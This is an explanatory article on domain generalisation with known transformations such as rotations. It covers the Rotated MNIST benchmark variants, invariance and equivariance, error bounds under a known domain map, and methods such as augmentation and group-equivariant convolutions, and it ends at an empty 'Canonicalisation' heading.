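# Known transformations between domains, such as rotations, as prior knowledge in domain generalisation

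## Domain generalisation and the rotated-digit benchmark

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it works on a source that supplied none of the training data. For example, a hospital may want to use a scan classifier trained on scans from four other hospitals, with different machines and patients. Usually nobody can write down how one hospital's scans differ from another's. But in a few cases, the images from one source are the images from another rotated by a known angle or enlarged by a known factor. Such a known transformation is prior knowledge, meaning information that the designer has before training and does not have to extract from the data. The standard example is Rotated MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits rotated by fixed angles.

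### Domains, and testing on a hidden one

Each source is a *domain*. Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues (2015) define a domain in *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders* as a probability distribution over pairs of an input $x$, such as an image, and its label $y$. Under this definition, frontal views of an object and views of it turned by 45° are two domains, as are two photograph collections that different research groups assembled.

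*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) formalises the problem with $d_{\mathrm{tr}}$ training domains. Domain $d$ supplies $n_d$ labelled examples $(x_i^d, y_i^d)$, drawn independently from that domain's distribution. The goal is a predictor $f$ that does well on one further domain, from which the learner receives neither inputs nor labels. In *domain adaptation*, which is easier, the learner also receives unlabelled inputs from the test domain. For example, diagnosing scans from a new hospital is an adaptation problem if the hospital provides undiagnosed scans before training, and a generalisation problem if it provides nothing.

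A learner with no data from the test domain has to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method in the field does this, and that the methods differ in what they assume to be constant and how they estimate it. A known transformation is an unusually strong assumption because it specifies exactly what changes between domains.

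The plain baseline makes no use of the domains. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) pools all the training examples and looks for the predictor with the smallest average error:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{\sum_d n_d} \sum_{d=1}^{d_{\mathrm{tr}}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \ell\big(f(x_i^d),\, y_i^d\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss function, which measures how wrong a single prediction is. The index $d$ is only for counting, so ERM would return the same predictor if the domain labels were shuffled.

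To measure domain generalisation, experimenters train on all domains but one and test on the one they held out. They repeat this with each domain held out in turn, and usually average the scores. Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Learn with Variational Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, call this the "leave-one-domain-out" strategy. It is easily confused with *leave-one-domain-out cross-validation*, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe as a way to choose a model's settings, such as its learning rate, and which uses only the training domains. With six domains, for example, the experimenter holds out the sixth for the final test. For each candidate setting, they train five models, each on four of the remaining domains, and score each model on the fifth. They then retrain on all five domains using the setting with the best average score, and test that model on the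 sixth.

### Rotations, orbits, invariance and equivariance

A rotation by an angle $\theta$ moves every point of the plane, written as a pair of coordinates measured from the centre of the image, according to the matrix

$$R(\theta) = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix}$$

If the top of a handwritten 1 lies at $(0, 1)$, a counterclockwise rotation by 15° moves it to about $(-0.26,\ 0.97)$, slightly left and slightly down. A rotation by 75° instead moves it to about $(-0.97,\ 0.26)$, leaving the 1 nearly on its side.

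Rotations form a *group*. As Cohen and Welling (2016) explain in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, this means that performing one transformation after another gives a transformation in the set, and that each transformation has an inverse in the set that undoes it. The set therefore also contains the transformation that changes nothing. For rotations, $R(\theta)R(\varphi) = R(\theta + \varphi)$ and $R(\theta)^{-1} = R(-\theta)$. A group can also be finite. Cohen and Welling use the four rotations by multiples of 90°, combined with shifts by whole pixels, and *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses the eight rotations by multiples of 45° as a stand-in for all rotations.

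The six rotations in Rotated MNIST (0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°) belong to the group of all rotations but do not form a group themselves. Rotating by 75° and then by 15° gives 90°, which is not in the set, and the set also lacks the −15° rotation that would undo the 15° one. Only 0° and 45° belong to the eight-rotation group, which consists of the multiples of 45°.

To rotate an image by an angle $\theta$, a program sets the brightness at each point $p$ to the brightness of the original at $R(-\theta)p$, the point that the rotation carries to $p$. A quarter turn about the centre of a square pixel grid maps pixels exactly onto pixels. For a turn of 15°, most of the points $R(-\theta)p$ fall between pixels, so the program has to estimate their brightness from neighbouring pixels. Two successive turns of 15° therefore give almost the same image as one turn of 30°, although the group law holds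 exactly for rotations of the plane.

Write $T_h x$ for the image that results when a transformation $h$ from a group $H$ acts on the image $x$. The *orbit* of $x$ is everything that the group can turn it into:

$$\mathrm{Orb}(x) = \{\, T_h x : h \in H \,\}$$

The orbit of a handwritten 4 under rotation is the set of images showing that 4 at every angle, which forms a closed loop in the space of images. A 4 written by another person lies on a different loop.

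A function $f$ is *invariant* if its output ignores the transformation:

$$f(T_h x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } h \in H$$

A digit classifier with this property gives the same answer for the upright 4 and for the 4 turned by 15°, but that answer can be wrong. A classifier that outputs "4" for every image is invariant, so invariance is useful only if the classifier is also accurate on at least part of each orbit.

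A function $\Phi$ is *equivariant* if its output changes along with the input in a matching way:

$$\Phi(T_h x) = T'_h\, \Phi(x) \quad \text{for all } h \in H$$

The operation $T'_h$ on the output can differ from the operation $T_h$ on the image. If a program measures the direction of a 4's long stroke in degrees, turning the digit by 15° adds 15 to the measurement, so $T_h$ rotates a picture and $T'_h$ adds a number. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_h$ leaves the output unchanged. Cohen and Welling argue that equivariance is more useful inside a network, because invariant features cannot show whether an object's parts are in the right arrangement. If an early layer discards the direction of every stroke, no later layer can recover the angle at which the strokes of a 4 meet.

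### How Rotated MNIST is built

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, long used as a standard benchmark in machine learning. Ghifary and colleagues made the rotated version, MNIST-r, in 2015. They picked 100 images of each digit at random from the MNIST training set and reduced them to 16 × 16 pixels to save computation. These 1,000 images became the 0° domain. Rotating them counterclockwise in steps of 15° produced five more domains, the last at 75°. Each experiment trains on five of the six domains (5,000 images) and tests on the sixth.

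The number that identifies a domain, here the angle, is its *domain parameter*. Ghifary and colleagues built three companion datasets. In one, the parameter is a scaling factor, and the digits shrink in steps to 0.6 of their original size. The other two use photographs of 80 objects from five camera positions, with pitch as the parameter in one set and yaw in the other. The angle is available as prior knowledge for both the rotated digits and the photographs, but a complete transformation between domains is known only for the digits. A formula can produce a rotated digit from the upright one, but a photograph of a cup from above does not contain the pixels needed to draw the cup from the side.

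Even for the digits, the rotation angle is slightly imprecise. Ghifary and colleagues note that the base domain is not at exactly 0°, since the original MNIST images vary in appearance. People write with different slants, so "15°" means 15° from each digit's original slant.

Later work mostly kept this setup. *DIVA* (2019) and Du and colleagues both use six domains of 1,000 images, with 100 per digit. Wang, Loog and van Gemert (2020) point out in *Respecting Domain Relations* that, in this usual version, every domain contains the same handwritten digits at a different angle. The domains therefore have the same mix of digits and the same handwriting, and differ only in rotation.

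It also means that every test image shows a digit the model has already trained on at five other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as a leak of test data into training. They also thought that a cap of 1,000 digits makes the task harder in an unrealistic way. DomainBed, the testbed they published with their paper, therefore divides all 70,000 MNIST digits evenly among the six angles, at the full 28 × 28 pixels, so each digit appears at only one angle and each domain holds roughly 11,700 images.

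The usual version tests a model on familiar handwriting at a new angle, after training on little data. In DomainBed the handwriting is also unfamiliar, and there is much more training data, so accuracy figures from the two versions are not comparable. DomainBed's division of the data also breaks up the matched sets, leaving no pairs for methods that require the same digit at two angles.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out adding extra rotated copies to the Rotated MNIST training set, and they train without them. They do so because the domains are synthetic, and anyone who knows how they were made also knows in advance which features will carry over to the hidden angle. Under this rule, the benchmark measures how well a method generalises from five angles to the hidden one without using the formula that produced them.

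### The other rotated MNIST

Research on equivariant networks uses a different dataset under the same name. Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) built it for *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures*, eight years before MNIST-r, and called it mnist-rot. They wanted digit problems with more sources of variation than plain MNIST, and other datasets in their suite put noise or photographs behind the digits. For mnist-rot, they repeatedly picked a digit, rotated it by an angle drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$ radians, and kept its label. They made 10,000 training images, 2,000 validation images and 50,000 test images. Some later papers, including *Local Group Invariant Representations via Orbit Embeddings* (2016), report 12,000 training images because they include the validation set.

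The mnist-rot dataset is not divided into domains, and its training and test images have the same distribution of angles. A good score therefore shows that a model copes with rotation when it has trained on every orientation, but not that it would cope with an orientation missing from training. *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017), which describes mnist-rot as the standard benchmark for rotation-equivariant models, tests this in a separate experiment. The networks train only on upright digits, and the test set is the remaining 58,000 digits, rotated to each of a series of angles in turn. This setup is close to domain generalisation with a single training domain.

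Other datasets also have similar names. The thesis *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) uses both mnist-rot and a set called MNIST-R, whose rotation angles range from −90° to 90°.

| Dataset | Angles | Images | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, usual version (MNIST-r) | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 1,000 digits, each at all six angles | six |
| Rotated MNIST in DomainBed | the same six | 70,000 digits, each at one angle | six |
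| mnist-rot | random, full circle | 12,000 for training and validation, 50,000 for testing | none |
| MNIST-R ("half-rotated") | −90° to 90° | 60,000 for training, 10,000 for testing | none |

### Inner angles and end angles

The six tests in Rotated MNIST differ in difficulty. The model has to *interpolate* when the hidden domain is 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°, because there are training angles on both sides, and *extrapolate* when it is 0° or 75°, because all the training angles lie on one side. Wang and colleagues explain the difference through the decision boundary, the border that a classifier draws between one digit and another. The boundary for 15° can be inferred from those for 0° and 30°, while the boundary for 75° can be inferred only from those for smaller angles. They expect the two end domains to be much harder than the others.

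Every hidden angle, inner or end, is exactly 15° from its nearest training angle, so distance does not explain the effect. The difference is that an end angle has a training neighbour on only one side. The slant of the handwriting probably adds to the effect. Some digits in the 0° domain lean towards 15°, and some in the 30° domain lean back towards it, so a model trained without the 15° domain still gets digits at about that angle from both sides. For 75°, only the 60° domain can supply such digits.

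Interpolation here is between angles, not pixel values. Averaging the pixels of a 4 at 0° and the same 4 at 30° gives two faint, overlapping 4s, which do not look like a 4 at 15°. A model that succeeds on an angle between those it was trained on must have learned something about how digits vary with angle, or at least features that vary little over 30°.

The benchmark has end angles only because its domains cover a 75° arc rather than the full circle. If the six domains were spaced 60° apart, from 0° to 300°, every hidden angle would have neighbours on both sides, though more distant ones. The arc also affects the choice of settings. When 75° is hidden, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each of the five angles from 0° to 60° in turn. Three of these are inner angles, so settings are chosen mostly for how well they interpolate, while the final test requires extrapolation.

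## What must be known about the relation, and why it is enough

A classifier trained on digits rotated by 0° to 60° can reliably classify digits rotated by 75° only if the two sets of digits are related. In Rotated MNIST, the designer's knowledge of this relation can range from the order of the domains to the formula that turns one domain into another. If the designer knows the formula and two further conditions hold, they can prove what the error at 75° will be before seeing any digits collected at that angle.

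### Five kinds of knowledge

The least a designer can know is the *order* of the domains, for example that domain C comes between B and D, without any record of the angles. This is enough to tell an inner domain from an end one and to find a hidden domain's nearest neighbours. A method can then assume that the images change gradually along the sequence. But the order doesn't give the distances between domains, so the domain after 60° could be at 61° or at 120°.

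*Numerical positions* give the distances between domains. A designer who knows the angles can give the classifier the angle as an extra input, or fit a curve to how the classifier's weights change between 0° and 60° and extend it to estimate the weights for 75°. Both approaches rely on the trend continuing past 60°. Neither uses the fact that the numbers are rotation angles, so the procedure would be the same if they were patients' ages.

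A designer may instead know only the *family of transformations*, which here means knowing that the domains differ by rotations about the centre of the image, but not which domain has which angle. They can then build a classifier that is invariant to every rotation, without using domain labels. This invariance can be too strong, because the family includes the half turn, which makes a 6 look like a 9.

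The most detailed knowledge is the *exact map with its parameter range*. The map is a function $G(x, e)$, called a *domain transformation model*, that turns a base image $x$ into the form it would have in domain $e$. For the benchmark, $G$ rotates $x$ by the angle $e$, which ranges from 0° to 75°. The designer can create the hidden domain by rotating training digits to 75° and keeping their labels, which DomainBed's rule against rotated copies is meant to prevent. They can also test a finished classifier at 75°, or at 52°, before anyone collects digits at those angles. Because they know the range, they don't need to make the classifier invariant to half turns, which will never occur.

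*Pairing* means knowing which individual examples correspond across domains, for instance that an image at 0° and another at 30° show the same handwritten 4. The designer can train the classifier to give both images the same answer without knowing what transformation relates them. However, the pairs cover only the training domains, so five domains from 0° to 60° provide no pair that includes an image at 75°.

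The angles determine the order of the domains, and a designer who has the exact map can generate as many pairs of matching images as they want. Little can be inferred in the other direction, and neither the order nor the pairs can be derived from the other.

### From a known map to a known error

Let $X$ be a random base image and $Y$ its label, and let $X^e$ and $Y^e$ be a random image and its label from domain $e$. For a classifier $f$, write $\mathrm{err}_0(f) = P(f(X) \neq Y)$ for the error on base images and $\mathrm{err}_e(f) = P(f(X^e) \neq Y^e)$ for the error in domain $e$. The argument has three premises:

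1. **Premise 1.** The inputs in domain $e$ are transformed base inputs, so $X^e$ has the same distribution as $G(X, e)$.
2. **Premise 2.** The transformation leaves the label unchanged, so $G(X, e)$ has the label $Y$ that $X$ had.
3. **Premise 3.** The classifier is invariant over every value of $e$ that the test may use, so $f(G(X, e)) = f(X)$ with probability 1.

It follows that the error in an unseen domain equals the base error:

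$$\mathrm{err}_e(f) = P\big(f(G(X,e)) \neq Y\big) = P\big(f(X) \neq Y\big) = \mathrm{err}_0(f)$$

Premises 1 and 2 justify the first step, which replaces the image and label from domain $e$ with a transformed base image and its original label. Premise 3 justifies the second step. Neither step requires data from domain $e$.

Real classifiers seldom satisfy Premise 3 exactly. Let $\delta_e = P(f(G(X,e)) \neq f(X))$ be the disagreement rate, the share of base images whose predicted label changes under the transformation. If $f$ gets the transformed image wrong, then either it already had the base image wrong or its answer changed. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

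$$\mathrm{err}_e(f) \le \mathrm{err}_0(f) + \delta_e$$

A classifier with 2% base error and 3% disagreement therefore has at most 5% error in domain $e$. Out of 10,000 digits, it misreads 200 when they are upright and changes its answer on 300 when they are rotated to 75°. At worst, all 300 changes make right answers wrong, which leaves 500 errors. At best, 200 of the changes correct the 200 mistakes, but the other 100 must make right answers wrong, which leaves 100 errors. The error at 75° is thus between 1% and 5%.

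A similar argument gives $\delta_e \le \mathrm{err}_0(f) + \mathrm{err}_e(f)$, because a classifier that labels both versions of a digit correctly gives them the same label. If its error is 2% at 0° and 2% at 75°, its predictions for the two versions can differ on at most 4% of digits. So when Premises 1 and 2 hold, every classifier that is accurate in both domains is approximately invariant, whether or not anyone designed it to be.

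Measuring $\delta_e$ requires no labels and no images from domain $e$. The designer rotates the base images and counts how many of the classifier's answers change. With 1,000 digits, a measured rate of 3% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Measuring the base error does require labels, and the digits must be ones the classifier did not train on.

The base domain need not be upright. If 0° is the hidden angle, the 15° domain can serve as the base, and $G$ turns its images back by 15°. The match is then slightly inexact, because rotating an image involves estimating its pixel values.

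### The same argument in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, develop this reasoning for general loss functions. They want the predictor whose expected loss is smallest in the worst domain, where the set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ of possible domains includes those without training data:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(X^e), Y^e\big)$$

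Their Assumption 4.1 is Premise 1: there exists a function $G$ such that $X^e$ has the distribution of $G(X,e)$ in every domain. Assumption 4.2 is Premise 2, stated in probabilities:

$$P(Y = y \mid X = x) = P\big(Y^e = y \mid X^e = G(x,e)\big)$$

This form allows ambiguous digits. If an upright scrawl is a 4 with probability 70% and a 9 with probability 30%, its rotated version must have the same probabilities.

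Proposition 4.3 uses the two assumptions to rewrite the problem as

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(G(X,e)), Y\big)$$

Every expectation is now over base examples, so the separate distributions of the unseen domains no longer appear, and the domains enter only through $G$. The proof splits the expected loss in domain $e$ into an average over images and, for each image, an average over its possible labels. Assumption 4.1 justifies replacing the images, and Assumption 4.2 justifies replacing the labels.

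The maximum over all domains remains, and it is hard to compute. Definition 4.4 provides a way to remove it. A classifier is *$G$-invariant* if $f(x) = f(G(x,e))$ for almost every base input $x$ and every $e$ in $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, which is Premise 3. For such a classifier, $f(X)$ can replace $f(G(X,e))$ in the loss. The loss then no longer depends on $e$, so there is nothing left to maximise. Proposition 4.5 concludes that, among $G$-invariant predictors, the worst-case problem is equivalent to

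$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(X), Y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = f(G(x,e)) \;\text{ for almost every } x \text{ and all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$$

This is ordinary learning on one distribution with a constraint added. The constraint also applies to the unseen domains, so the designer can check it only by knowing what $G$ does there. Robey and colleagues give rotations of MNIST digits as an example where a formula for $G$ may be available. They consider a formula difficult or impossible to obtain for most problems, and learn an approximate $G$ from the training domains instead.

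Definition 4.4 concerns only the predictions, so the classifier's internal features may differ from one angle to another as long as the prediction stays the same. Wang and colleagues also argue for aligning predictions, because forcing features to match across domains can discard information that the classifier needs.

Exact equality is hard to enforce in training, so Robey and colleagues train with a relaxed problem, in which the average distance between $f(X)$ and $f(G(X,e))$ may be as large as a margin $\gamma$. They show that this relaxation changes the lowest achievable loss by at most $L\gamma$, where $L$ limits how fast that loss can change with $\gamma$. This result covers only the lowest achievable loss, whereas the bound with $\delta_e$ applies to any given classifier.

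### An accurate invariant classifier has to exist

Proposition 4.5 compares $G$-invariant predictors only with each other. Whether restricting the choice to them raises the lowest achievable worst-case error depends on the task. Suppose the base domain is one of the possible test domains. Then any classifier's worst-case error is at least its base error. So if some invariant classifier has the lowest base error that any classifier can achieve, it also has the lowest possible worst-case error.

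For some tasks no such classifier exists. Suppose test digits may be rotated by any angle, upside-down 6s look exactly like 9s, and 6s and 9s each make up 10% of the digits. An invariant classifier must give a 6 and its lookalike 9 the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong, and its base error is at least 10%. The central argument still applies, so the classifier has the same error at every angle. A classifier that doesn't have to be invariant might have an error of 2% on upright digits.

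This conflict does not arise on the benchmark's 75° arc. Definition 4.4 compares each base digit only with its own versions up to 75°, and a 6 turned by 75° is still far from a 9. Invariance under the whole group of rotations is a stronger requirement, because small turns add up to a half turn. So the range of $e$ is a substantial part of what the designer has to know.

### How each premise can fail

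Premise 1 fails if the hidden domain differs from the others in more than rotation. For example, the digits at 75° might come from a country where people put a bar through their 7s. If 7s make up a tenth of the digits and the classifier misclassifies half of the barred ones, the error rises by up to 5 percentage points, even if rotation has no effect on the classifier's predictions.

In another sense, Premise 1 almost never fails. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, point to Brenier's theorem, which guarantees, under mild conditions, that for any two distributions of numerical inputs some map carries one onto the other. There is therefore nearly always some $G$ that turns upright digits into tilted digits with barred 7s, and Assumption 4.1, which requires only that some $G$ exists, rules out very little.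 But the theorem allows that map to turn 3s into 8s. The substantial claims are that $G$ is the map the designer has written down and that it preserves labels.

Premise 2 fails in ColoredMNIST, a dataset of digits whose colour depends on their label. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, describe how this misleads a classifier. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training domains, but its link to the label is reversed in the test domain. If red digits mostly had label 0 in training, they mostly have label 1 in the test domain. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset does not satisfy their assumptions, because the label helps to produce the image, whereas $G$ takes only $x$ and $e$ as inputs.

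Even so, Robey and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on ColoredMNIST, so the premises are sufficient for success but not necessary. The method probably succeeds here because invariance to recolouring pushes the classifier to rely on shape, whose relation to the label does not reverse.

For Premise 3, Montasser and colleagues give a one-dimensional counterexample. All the data sit at the number 5 with a negative label, and the transformations add 1, 2, 3 and so on without changing the label. A learner that trains on shifts up to 10 could return the rule "negative up to 15, positive above", which is right for every training shift and wrong for every larger one. Similarly, a digit classifier could give the same answer for a digit at every angle from 0° to 60° and a different one at 75°. Invariance at the training angles does not guarantee invariance at the hidden angle, so the designer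 has to check it there using $G$, or build it into the classifier for the whole range.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Without any assumption about the hidden domain, no method can be reliable. Two worlds could have the same training data at 0° to 60° and the same images at 75°, but different labels for those images. In one world the digits at 75° keep their usual labels, while in the other the labeller used a shifted code, so that a 4 is labelled 5, and so on. A learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same classifier. For each image at 75°, the classifier's answer can match at most one of the two labels. Its error rates at 75° in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

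Premise 2 rules out the world with the shifted code. Unlabelled 75° images would not rule it out, because the images are identical in both worlds. So domain adaptation, in which the learner has such images, also needs assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) study which assumptions about the relation between the two distributions allow domain adaptation to succeed.

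Krueger and colleagues conclude that, since no method can generalise to arbitrary domains, the choice of test domains to prepare for expresses a method's assumptions. One common choice is every mixture of the training domains. This excludes the end angles of Rotated MNIST, since no mixture of digits at 0° to 60° contains a digit at 75°. Krueger and colleagues instead assume that test domains will differ in the same ways as the training domains, though perhaps by more. They have to estimate those ways from the data, whereas a designer who knows the rotation formula and its range can list the possible test domains.

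### How much correct invariance is worth

A known map also reduces the amount of data that a learner needs. Montasser and colleagues consider a set $\mathcal{T}$ of known transformations and look for one predictor that does well on every transformed version of the training distribution. Their rule picks, from a class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors, the one whose highest training error over all the transformations is smallest. They prove for two-class problems that, with probability $1-\eta$, its worst-case error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class once the number of training examples reaches

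$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H} \circ \mathcal{T}) + \log(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{H} \circ \mathcal{T}$ is the set of functions that first transform the input and then apply a candidate predictor. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{vc}$, is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The theorem does not require the transformations to form a group or the predictor to be invariant, although the inequality for $\delta_e$ implies that a predictor with low error on all versions will be nearly invariant.

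With $k$ transformations, the required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of $k$, whereas it would grow in proportion to $k$ if the learner had to collect separate data from $k$ unrelated domains. Montasser and colleagues attribute this difference to the known transformations, which let the learner make $k$ examples out of each one collected. With six rotation angles, for example, one handwritten digit yields six examples.

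Montasser and colleagues find that the VC dimension need not increase when predictors are combined with linear transformations. Rotating a pixel image is linear, because each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones. If the predictor's first step multiplies the image by a matrix, rotating the image beforehand is equivalent to using a different matrix, so the class already contains the combined function. This reasoning requires that the first step can be any matrix, as in a fully connected layer. Convolutional layers don't meet this requirement, although Montasser and colleagues list convolutional networks among the models their result covers.

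These guarantees are upper limits on error, and they do not show that an invariant model beats an ordinary one. An ordinary model might learn the invariance from the data and do just as well. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, address this by computing the difference in test error exactly. They start with any predictor $f$ and average its output over all transformed copies of the input:

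$$\bar f(x) = \int_{\mathcal{G}} f(gx)\, d\lambda(g)$$

The integral gives equal weight to every transformation $g$ in the group $\mathcal{G}$, so $\bar f$ is invariant. The remainder $f^\perp = f - \bar f$ is the part of $f$ that varies along an orbit and averages to zero over it. For a predictor with a single numerical output and an invariant target, their Lemma 6 states that averaging lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of this remainder:

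$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \bar f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f^\perp(X)^2\big]$$

The benefit is positive unless $f$ was already invariant. The lemma covers any predictor with finite mean square, including a neural network. It requires the group to be compact, as the group of rotations is, and the true function to be invariant. The label noise must have mean zero and be independent of the input. The distribution of inputs must also be invariant, meaning that transforming every input leaves the distribution unchanged.

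Elesedy and Zaidi then calculate the size of the benefit for linear regression by least squares, with $d$ independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance and $n$ training examples. They also require the transformations to preserve lengths. If $n > d + 1$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected reduction in error is

$$\sigma^2\, \frac{\dim A}{n - d - 1}$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of dimensions that invariance removes from the space of linear predictors. Quarter turns of a 16 × 16 image provide an example. The image has 256 pixels, and quarter turns permute them in groups of four. An invariant linear predictor gives all the pixels in a group the same weight, so it has 64 free weights instead of 256, and $\dim A = 192$. With 1,000 examples, the reduction is $192/743$, or about $0.26\,\sigma^2$. The ordinary predictor's error above the unavoidable noise is $256/743$, about $0.34\,\sigma^2$,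 so invariance removes three quarters of it. Real digit images are not Gaussian, and these numbers only illustrate the formula.

A symmetry that constrains the predictor less gives a smaller benefit. If the only transformation is a reflection that flips the sign of one input, then $\dim A = 1$, and the benefit is tiny unless $n$ is close to $d$. The expected benefit grows without limit as $n$ approaches $d$, where ordinary least squares becomes unstable. With fewer examples than inputs, the benefit is generally positive even without noise, because the data no longer determine all the weights. Elesedy and Zaidi prove a corresponding result for equivariant targets, with $\dim A$ replaced by the number of weights in an unrestricted linear map minus the number in an equivariant one.

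A learner can know the right symmetry and still use it suboptimally. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao (2022) finds that data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples, does not make optimal use of the data, even when some candidate predictor fits all the original and transformed examples. When no candidate predictor does, an optimal algorithm has to treat original and transformed examples differently, but augmentation mixes them together.

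The theorems of Elesedy and Zaidi concern new examples from the training distribution. They also require that transforming the inputs leave their distribution unchanged, which rules out a shift between domains. The condition holds for mnist-rot, where every orientation is equally common, but not for Rotated MNIST, whose angles stop at 75°. Without it, averaging predictions over rotations can do harm. A network trained only on upright digits may classify an upright 4 correctly but give arbitrary predictions for the same 4 at 90° and 180°, and averaging over the full circle would mix those predictions into the correct one.

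## Building a known transformation into a model

A designer who knows the transformation $G(x, e)$ can use it in four ways besides averaging a trained network's predictions over rotations. They can rotate the training images, build rotations into the network's layers, turn each image to a standard angle before classifying it, or penalise the network in training when its outputs for $x$ and $G(x, e)$ differ. All four methods aim at the invariance of Premise 3, but they don't all achieve it exactly, and they have different drawbacks.

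### Augmentation with sampled angles

Data augmentation changes only the training data. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, draw an angle from the range expected at test time.
3. Rotate the image to that angle and keep its label.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the average loss on the rotated batch.

If an image already has a known angle, the program rotates it by the difference. A digit from the 45° domain that draws 75° turns by a further 30°. Over many steps, the network approximately minimises

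$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{e \sim q}\; \ell\big(f(G(x_i, e)),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a base image and $q$ is the distribution of angles that the designer chose. If $q$ covers 0° to 75°, the hidden angle is no longer new to the network, which has trained on artificial 75° digits. But nothing forces the network to give the same answer at two angles. Training only rewards it for being right at both.

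The augmentation should also cover every class. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) rotated MNIST digits to evenly spaced angles around the full circle and left out the upright images of one class. With eight angles, for example, a network might train on 5s at seven angles and on the other nine digits at all eight. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did considerably worse on the missing upright images than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did. The networks did not reliably apply to the tenth digit what they had learned about rotation from the other nine. A designer who knows $G$ can generate the missing images.

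### Equivariant convolution and pooling over the group

An ordinary convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. Cohen and Welling's group-equivariant convolution also applies the filter at several orientations.

Take a 3 × 3 image of a 7 and a 2 × 2 filter that detects a corner:

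$$x = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \psi = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The filter fits over the image in four positions. At the top right, it covers the corner of the 7 and gives $1 + 1 - 0 + 1 = 3$, its highest possible score. The four scores form a 2 × 2 map. The layer then turns the filter counterclockwise by 90°, 180° and 270° and computes a map for each orientation. The table shows all four maps, first for the upright 7 and then for the same 7 turned counterclockwise by 90°.

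| Filter turned by | Map for the upright 7 | Map for the turned 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | $\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$ | $\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ |
| 90° | $\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ | $\begin{bmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ |
| 180° | $\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ | $\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ |
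| 270° | $\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$ | $\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ |

When the 7 is rotated by 90°, each map also rotates by 90° and moves down one row, with the bottom map moving to the top. This is equivariance, and the operation $T'_h$ on the output is the rotation and the shift combined. *Pooling over the group* then takes the largest score across the four orientations. If the network also takes the largest score across positions, the result is 3 for both images, so it is invariant. An ordinary layer computes only the top row, where the largest score drops from 3 to 2 when the 7 is rotated.

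A deeper equivariant layer receives all four maps as input. Its filters have separate weights for each orientation, and when the layer turns a filter, it also shifts these weights from one orientation to the next. The layer can therefore detect a corner and a stroke at a particular angle to each other, however the digit is rotated. For this reason, pooling over the group comes at the end.

The extra maps take memory and computation. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) halved the number of filters per layer so that their quarter-turn network had about as many weights as an ordinary one. Such a network still produces twice as many maps as the ordinary one, and its layers need about four times as many multiplications.

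Invariance under quarter turns can help on Rotated MNIST even though no two of its domains are a quarter turn apart. A network with this invariance treats the 0° domain as if it were also a 90° domain. When 75° is hidden, it lies between 60° and 90°, so the network interpolates rather than extrapolates. In the same way, the 75° domain also serves as a −15° domain when 0° is hidden. However, the network is also invariant under half turns, which makes 6s hard to distinguish from 9s.

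### Canonicalisation

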